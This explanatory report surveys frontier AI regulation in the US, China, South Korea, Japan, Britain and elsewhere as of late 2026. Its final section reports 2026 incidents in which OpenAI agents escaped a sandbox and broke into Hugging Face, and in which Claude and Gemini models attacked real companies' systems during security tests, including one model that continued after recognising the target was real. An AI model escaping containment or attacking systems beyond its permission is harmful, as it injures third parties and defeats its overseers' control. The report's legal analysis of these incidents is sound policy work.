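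An audit of this kind checks compliance. If a framework promises a certain test for biological risk before each release, the auditor can find out whether the company ran the test and acted on the result. The auditor mostly doesn't judge whether the test was good, because the law doesn't define a good test. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement with a mixed record in financial auditing. State officials see only a redacted report. Even so, an outside auditor with access to internal records could catch a company that doesn't follow its published policy, which neither California nor New York has a routine way to detect.

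### How large the fines are

For the smallest company that qualifies as large, the maximum fine for a first violation comes to

$1,000,000 ÷ $500,000,000 = 0.2% of annual revenue

Fines of 1 million or 3 million dollars are negligible for the biggest companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about 350 billion dollars in 2024, which means it took in 1 million dollars about every minute and a half and 3 million in less than five minutes. The EU's AI Act would allow a fine of up to 3% of that revenue, or 10.5 billion dollars.

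Fines apply to each violation, so several breaches could add up, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general would bring bad publicity and make internal documents public. Those consequences could easily hurt a developer more than the fine. But the fine alone gives a large developer almost no financial reason to delay a profitable release, and New York's original figure of 30 million dollars would have made little difference.

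### Washington's attempts to override the states

Opponents of state AI laws argue that a model sold nationwide should not have to satisfy up to fifty legislatures. In May 2025 the House of Representatives included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in a budget bill. Republican governors and Democrats objected, and on 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Supporters later tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill and failed again.

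On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that aimed to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. The order could not repeal any state law, because only Congress, a federal agency using powers granted by Congress, or a court can set one aside. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has made this argument against every federal attempt to limit state AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

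In court, the Justice Department has to show that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. It can argue that a state is regulating business beyond its borders, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the pigs live outside the state. A free speech argument is stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech and other contested content. A developer could make a similar argument about its compulsory safety framework, but the comparison isn't close, because a description of security tests is more like an ordinary product disclosure than an opinion on hate speech.

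The main court fight has been over Colorado's AI law, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes. The law covers AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so even a ruling against it might have little bearing on frontier safety. SB 53 has meanwhile remained in force.

Congress came closest to a compromise on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The 269-page draft would have preempted, or displaced, state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions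 and consumer groups also objected.

On audits alone, the draft was stricter than Illinois, which requires them once a year. A single federal rule would also cover developers nationwide and could give inspectors powers that no state has created. The worry is that states would give up existing laws for a federal regime that a later Congress or a reluctant agency could leave unused. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also weak for frontier safety. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states' shared thresholds and definitions have in effect created a national standard.

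The state laws allow for a federal one. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California and New York may let a company meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required audits at least as strict as its own.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, so the accord is about existing systems as well as hypothetical ones. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

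*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was nevertheless considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company promised:

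- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- also by 31 January, aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance

The accord's controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House passage quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. The passage covers what a model does inside a company as well as after release. On this point the accord goes further than the state laws, which require a developer to describe its controls but don't say what the controls should achieve.

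The auditors will also start a year earlier than under Illinois law, though Stan notes that they have no deadline to finish. The published commitments also set no date for releasing the findings, whereas an Illinois developer will have 30 days. A signatory that misses a deadline breaks no law. It might face action from the Federal Trade Commission if it falsely told the public that it had complied, because the commission, which has already sent demands to developers, can act against deceptive business claims.

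### Bills to ban superintelligence and the next Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

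Unlike the state laws, the bill would intervene before a dangerous model exists. Its list of precursors is hard to get right, because a short list could miss a dangerous system and a broad one would cover ordinary products. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill already covers such products. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to explain to voters but still hard to draft, because developers already use models for much of their own programming and research.

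Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Every bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, including the Sanders and Casar bill. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). A committee could use subpoenas to demand internal safety records that no state law lets officials see.

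New legislation is harder because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes unless two-thirds of both houses override him. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need the president's signature. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue. A law requiring audits looks like the most plausible compromise, since the White House has asked for audits and the leading companies have agreed to hire auditors.

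### Export controls on chips

The federal government already has binding rules in one area, export controls, and uses them. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which sensitive goods need a licence before they leave the country. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has loosened and tightened the details several times. Anyone who deliberately breaks these rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. By comparison, a large developer that hides a critical safety incident faces a fine of up to $1 million under California law.

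The original rules left a gap because a Chinese laboratory could rent Nvidia chips in a data centre in another country without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

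These controls determine who can train a large model and how quickly. They apply before training begins, earlier than almost anything in the AI Act or the state laws, but a licence to use chips does not require the holder to test the resulting model for dangerous capabilities. The controls also do not affect an American developer, however many chips it buys, or a model whose weights are already public.

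The Biden administration tried to extend export controls to AI models. A rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Recent proposals focus on hardware again. In early December 2026, Congress was considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

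## The rules in China, South Korea, Japan, Britain and other countries

China had binding rules for generative AI by August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force, and its officials test chatbots before the public can use them. South Korea has a law with a compute threshold like California's. Japan and Britain rely on companies' cooperation. Few other governments have written rules for frontier models, though many regulate what people may do with AI.

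### China's filing system

China regulates AI through separate measures instead of one general law. Most of them come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. Its first AI rules took effect in March 2022 and cover recommendation algorithms, such as those that pick videos for a user's feed. If an algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company must file it with the CAC within ten working days of launching the service. According to Sabio's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*, the company must name the staff responsible and describe the algorithm's function, security controls and emergency plans. In January 2023 the CAC extended the duty to "deep synthesis", its term for software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video.

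The rules on generative AI followed on 15 August 2023. The CAC's draft would have made every provider pass a security assessment before launch, but companies including Baidu and Xiaomi objected. According to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, the final version covers only services offered to the public in China and requires the assessment only for those with "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization". The requirement almost always applies to a general-purpose chatbot for Chinese consumers, but not to a model that a company uses only internally.

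In China, a company that develops, fine-tunes or hosts its own model must complete a full filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* An app built on a model that someone else has already filed only needs to be registered with a local office. Companies had filed 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 988 by the end of June 2026. A live service must display its filing or registration number where users can see it.

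### What a developer submits and what officials test

The developer applies to the CAC's provincial office with a security self-assessment, the terms of service, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), developers must also disclose in their filings how they handle risk management, data protection, human oversight and content moderation. Provincial officials receive test accounts and put their own questions to the model, and the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. Legally this is only a filing, but it works as an approval because the company may not open the service to the public without it.

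A document of February 2024 from the national cybersecurity standards committee, available in translation as ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, sets the pass marks for the self-assessment. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The developer must show that:

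- people checked at least 4,000 random items of training data and found at least 96% acceptable
- the model gave acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 or more test questions
- it refused at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse
- it refused no more than 5% of ordinary questions, including ones about Chinese politics and history

The limit on refusing ordinary questions stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that declines to discuss anything sensitive. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025. Tech Jack Solutions reports that officials often reject applications because their keyword lists are too thin, particularly on political content.

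### Labels, the Cybersecurity Law and a voluntary framework

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese services have also had to label what their models produce. Users must be able to see or hear some of the labels, such as a line of text on a generated video. Others are in the file's metadata and identify the provider. Social media platforms must check for these hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic. The rules help against deepfakes and fraud but don't stop a model from writing malicious code.

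China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), it raised the fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties, to as much as 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million dollars) in the worst cases, and gave the authorities wider powers over foreign organisations that endanger Chinese networks. It also added Article 20, which covers AI. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* reports that some legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for an article on AI because the technology was spreading so quickly. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but gives developers no specific duties. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* calls it a general clause that may prepare the way for further regulations.

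China's official text on the most serious AI risks is not binding. The standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it recommends safeguards at each stage of a model's life. Regulators may draw on it when they write new standards.

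### How far the Chinese review reaches frontier risks

China's system arguably gives the government more power before release than American law does. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, which no official in California, New York or Illinois can do on safety grounds. OpenAI did limit the first release of GPT-5.6, but voluntarily, at the US government's request. The CAC already has the accounts, staff and routine for testing, so it could add questions about pathogens by changing a technical standard. Under the 2024 requirements, providers are to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for biological and chemical weapons.

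That passage is in the general provisions, however, and no pass mark goes with it. The tests that do have pass marks suit a different problem. A model can fail 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass, which may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward answers. If one of the 100 were a workable recipe for a nerve agent, it wouldn't be. Asking a chatbot questions also gives little idea of what an agent will do over several days with access to a computer network. And the number of services filed rose from 796 at the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, to 988 four months later:

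(988 − 796) ÷ 4 = 48 filings a month

Officials who handle 48 services a month are unlikely to spend weeks examining each one, although they could in principle do so for the few most capable models.

The review also starts late. If a Chinese company trained the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model from the previous section and used it internally for four months, it would not have to file anything during that time. In California, officials could learn something about those months from the quarterly summaries. Publishing the weights on a foreign site also may not count as a service to the Chinese public, which matters because Chinese open-weight models have spread so widely.

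Recent Chinese rule-making still focuses on users and content. DLA Piper describes a requirement for a "minor mode" with usage limits and periodic reminders of reality, as well as April 2026 draft rules on virtual avatars.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen, writing for IAPP, divides it into three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader duties for AI in sensitive uses such as health care. Korean officials called the frontier rules a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), but the EU's duties for frontier models began in August 2025, and California's law took effect three weeks before Korea's.

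The safety duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act apply only to AI systems that meet three conditions, according to *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (Yoon, 2026). The system's cumulative training compute must be at least 10^26 operations, it must use cutting-edge technology, and there must be concern that it could pose a grave risk to fundamental rights. The company then has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and monitor it continuously. It must also submit the results to the government, as Baker Botts explained when the ministry published its draft rules.

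The example model would meet the compute condition, but in Korea, unlike California, the ministry must also be satisfied about the technology and the risk. In January 2026 the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met all the criteria, and it does not appear to have named one since. Compute alone probably doesn't explain this, since Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The other two conditions give the government wide discretion to decide that no model qualifies.

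The Act applies to companies abroad if their activities affect the Korean market or Korean users. Large foreign companies without an office in Korea must appoint a representative there. Mondaq reported that the draft decree applied this requirement to companies meeting any one of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won, revenue from AI services of 10 billion won, or a daily average of a million Korean users over three months. The US International Trade Administration, in *South Korea AI Basic Act*, advises American companies to check their compliance before launching in Korea.

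Here too, the law mostly doesn't cover internal use. The lawyer Lee (2026) explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that the Act regulates companies that provide AI or products built on it, and that a company doesn't fall into that group merely because its staff use AI for internal work such as summarising documents. A laboratory whose agents run experiments day and night is a very different case, but it could make the same argument until it offered the model to somebody else.

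The penalties are tiny. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,300 dollars. Cooley (2026) lists the failure to appoint a representative among the grounds for a fine, along with defying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. A company that neglects its safety duties would normally get an order first and pay only if it ignored it. For a foreign company with just enough AI revenue to need a representative, the maximum comes to

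30,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 0.3% of that revenue

The fine is too small to matter to OpenAI or Google. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will not investigate or fine anyone. The duties already apply, but for now companies can expect only advice from the ministry. Most of that advice is about other parts of the law. Of 461 online queries to the ministry's support desk by September 2026, 212 concerned transparency duties, such as labelling generated content (Cho, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

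Korean legislators are already trying to strengthen the Act. Ahn (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that they introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. In November the presidential council on AI strategy decided to revise the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to Kim (2026) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. But the council wants separate legislation for defence and national security, because the Act doesn't cover them.

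### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the law came fully into force that September. It mainly encourages AI research and use. It set up a headquarters led by the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member, and required a national plan for AI. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. It also has no compute threshold, deadline for reporting incidents or licensing requirement.

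The government's reasoning was partly economic. Japan had fallen behind other rich countries in private AI investment and everyday use of AI, and ministers worried that heavy rules would widen the gap. They also argued that existing laws on crime, copyright and personal data already dealt with much of the harm. But surveys had shown that many Japanese people distrusted AI and wanted regulation, so the Act lets the government investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, give the companies guidance, and tell the public what it found. Naming a company in this way can seriously damage it, because large customers and ministries in Japan care about a supplier's reputation.

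In January 2026, the Japanese government asked X, the social network that carries xAI's chatbot Grok, to improve its safeguards after Grok users had generated sexualised images of real people without their consent. Publicity is better suited to a case like this, where the harm is visible and the company depends on users, than to a dangerous capability that only the developer has seen. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes guidance and works on testing methods, but it cannot order a developer to hand over a model.

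### Britain's tests by agreement

Britain has one of the strongest government AI testing teams in the world but no frontier AI law for it to enforce. The AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber abilities, often before release, and gives its findings to the company. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Its tests also inform ministers. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister (Narayan, 2026) cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

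The institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and in autumn 2026 its access depended on decisions made in Washington. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that the two companies might not let the institute test their new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Britain had done nothing to offend the companies, but the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release. The administration reversed that decision in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

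The governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that, once in office, the party told a parliamentary committee it would soon consult on legislation and would put the institute on a statutory footing. It has not introduced a bill, and Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October 2026 ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks to address.

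Parliament has become impatient. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new law and a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The government's reply in November emphasised existing regulators. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no legal power to get access to models, no compulsory incident reporting, no controls on training and internal use, and no power to halt a release.

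Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that international principles should come before a national AI law. Britain hopes to agree these principles in a proposed Manchester Compact. The government has no timetable for a national law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). For now, it is relying on its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under cybersecurity rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Burnham accepted that the bill does not fully address AI.

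On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that an AI law was not something any one country could pass. He argued that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it passed its own law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

The first claim is too strong, since California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have all passed laws on frontier models. The worry about access is more reasonable. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and a company could launch in Britain last or not at all if the rules were expensive to follow. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell in the EU despite its heavier duties and fines. A short British law that required the reports these companies already write for the EU, and time to test each model, would give them little reason to leave. Demanding something no other government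 requires would be riskier.

| Country | Whom the frontier or generative AI rules bind | When they apply | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Before public launch and afterwards | Refusal of the filing, suspension of the service, fines |
| South Korea | Developers of systems that meet all three conditions, including foreign ones | Throughout the system's life | A corrective order, then up to 30 million won; nothing during the grace period |
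| Japan | Companies that develop or use AI, through a duty to cooperate | No fixed stage | Guidance and publicity |
| Britain | Nobody | Before release, if the company agrees | Nothing in law |

### Vietnam, India, Brazil and the Gulf

Vietnam has moved fastest among countries without a frontier developer. Its National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, and providers of high-risk systems must assess them and ensure that people can oversee them. Existing systems generally have until March 2027 to comply, while those in health, education and finance have until September 2027. The categories depend mainly on what a system is used for, so the law affects a hospital's diagnostic software much more directly than the training of a general-purpose model in California.

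India decided against a general AI law in its governance guidelines of November 2025, which rely on existing statutes and voluntary measures. Its rules on synthetic media, however, are binding. Since 20 February 2026, online platforms have had to label AI-generated content and, in most cases, remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. A platform that fails to do so can lose its legal protection against claims over what its users post, but this penalty gives AI developers no reason to test their models for biological risks.

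Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024 with fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue. It includes duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, so it would be closer to the EU's approach than the Indian or Vietnamese rules are. The Chamber of Deputies had not approved it by early 2026.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia govern AI mostly through strategies and ethical principles. Both have state-backed developers, though their models trail the leading ones, and both are building very large data centres. These sites give them some power over training, because a government can set conditions for electricity, land and construction. So far, the strictest AI-related conditions on the sites probably come from the United States. In November 2025, it approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to a company in each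 country, with security and reporting requirements attached.

### What a country without its own developers can enforce

Such a government can penalise a foreign company through whatever it has in the country, set conditions for hospitals and banks that use the model, or block a service. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the same kind of images that worried Japan, and both restored access within about three weeks, after the company offered new safeguards. Neither country has a frontier developer, and neither had an AI law on the subject. Both used ordinary powers over online content, and the company responded sooner than most safety regulators could expect.

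Those powers work best against visible harm. Indonesia's government has no inspector at a laboratory in San Francisco and can't find out what a model did during four months of internal use unless the company or the American authorities share the information.

Countries also depend on foreign models. In June 2026 the United States imposed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Ha Jung-woo, who now helps to lead South Korea's AI strategy council, has warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, 2026). Ha wants Korea to build more capable models of its own. Few countries can afford to do that, and until they can, carrying out a threat to shut out a foreign model will hurt their own companies and public services as well as the developer.

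## The laboratory incidents of summer 2026 and which laws covered them

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. The companies ran the tests for their own research, at a stage that most AI laws do not regulate. Regulators, lawyers and the companies have argued ever since about which laws applied.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

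OpenAI tested how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran both as agents in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. It left out the safeguards used in customers' versions because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents found a way out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI (2026) found no sign of a wider aim and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

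The agents took credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code from Hugging Face. They also got into four accounts on other online services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. Fortune (2026) reported that safeguards on the first AI model the team tried hindered its defensive work, so the team switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

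Legal deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so the dates matter. Except for GPT-5.6's launch date, the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 8 July | Agents get round the controls and reach the internet |
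| 9 July | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described other warnings. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. It made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents escaped through a different flaw the next day.

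California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, the company made the connection itself after contacting Hugging Face about exposed credentials. The two accounts may describe the same conversation from different sides.

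### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had got into real systems belonging to three organisations, and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic told the Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. For most of each run, they treated the real companies they found as part of the exercise.

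The worst case involved Claude Opus 4.7, which took credentials from one company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real but continued. Mythos 5 put a harmful software package online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. A research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

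The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July and wrote to the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the open connection supports it. Opus 4.7's behaviour supports it less, since the model continued attacking after recognising that it should not.

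Then, on 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### Whether the AI Act covers a test

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

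Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, concludes that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never anticipated agents escaping during a test. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares the escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Scannell and the official both spoke to Euronews, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises its report.

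For OpenAI's prototype, the Act's text supports Scannell. The company never placed the prototype on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. An agent that breaks into a server hasn't been supplied to anyone, and Article 2 doesn't treat an effect on the market as a substitute for supply. The virus comparison is also awkward for the Commission, because laws on dangerous pathogens bind a laboratory while the virus is still inside, and Article 2(8) rules out that kind of early control for AI.

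Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act does cover. OpenAI's agents did end up in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial outside the laboratory that aims to gather reliable data, which suggests a test the company chose to run. The EU's Court of Justice often interprets a law by its purpose, so it might extend the exception to an accident, though that would be a stretch.

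The Commission has a better argument for applying the AI Act to GPT-5.6 Sol. Euronews described the incidents as happening before the models were on the EU market, but OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two days before its agents began to compromise Hugging Face. If the launch included Europe, the exemption in Article 2(8) for testing before release no longer covered tests of Sol after 9 July. OpenAI could reply that the version under test, which refused fewer requests, was not the one on sale, and that the prototype did most of the damage. The Commission's argument could also apply to Anthropic's Opus 4.7, but only to tests run after that model's release.

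The Commission could also rely on Article 55, because it covers systemic risks from a model's development. Both companies were already providers because of earlier models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then judge the company's risk management and would not need to show that the test itself was illegal. But the duty applies to particular models, so it is easier to apply to Sol than to a prototype that was not on sale.

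Timing is another obstacle, because both sets of incidents ended before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, and EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining a company over a failure that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company hadn't corrected.

### When staff use a model internally

Internal deployment raises a different problem from testing. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an AI safety organisation's legal memorandum on this problem. Apollo argues that Article 2(8) exempts only work done before any deployment, including deployment inside the company.

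The argument starts from the Act's scope, which covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, as well as those it sells. A general-purpose model is of little use to staff until the developer combines it with an interface and tools, which makes it part of a system. Under Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, a model built into such a system should count as placed on the market. On this reading, the developer's duties for the model can begin with internal use if there is some connection to the EU, such as staff who use the system there.

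Recital 97 only partly supports Apollo. It exempts developers from the model rules when they use their own models for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which helps Apollo with frontier models. A recital can only guide the interpretation of an article, however, and cannot override it.

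Apollo interprets the research exemption in Article 2(6) narrowly, as covering only models built and used solely for science, as opposed to research aimed at products. It borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as controlled work on a laboratory scale. On this reading, a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks would qualify, but one that writes code for a company's next product would not. OpenAI ran its cyber tests partly to decide what safeguards its products needed, so Article 2(6) looks like a weak defence for Sol. It might work better for the prototype, and Apollo accepts that the Commission could adopt a broader view of science.

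Suppose the company from the earlier examples uses its 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model internally for four months. On Apollo's reading, the Act would apply from the day the company's programmers in Paris started using the model to write product code. If all the staff were in California and no output reached Europe, the Act would probably not apply until the first sale.

However, the Commission would have no case over the prototype under Apollo's reading either. A model under evaluation has not yet been deployed, even internally, so the test would still be exempt. The outcome might differ if OpenAI's staff had also been using the prototype for ordinary work.

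### Requests for information from Brussels

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reported that both companies had told EU officials about the incidents.

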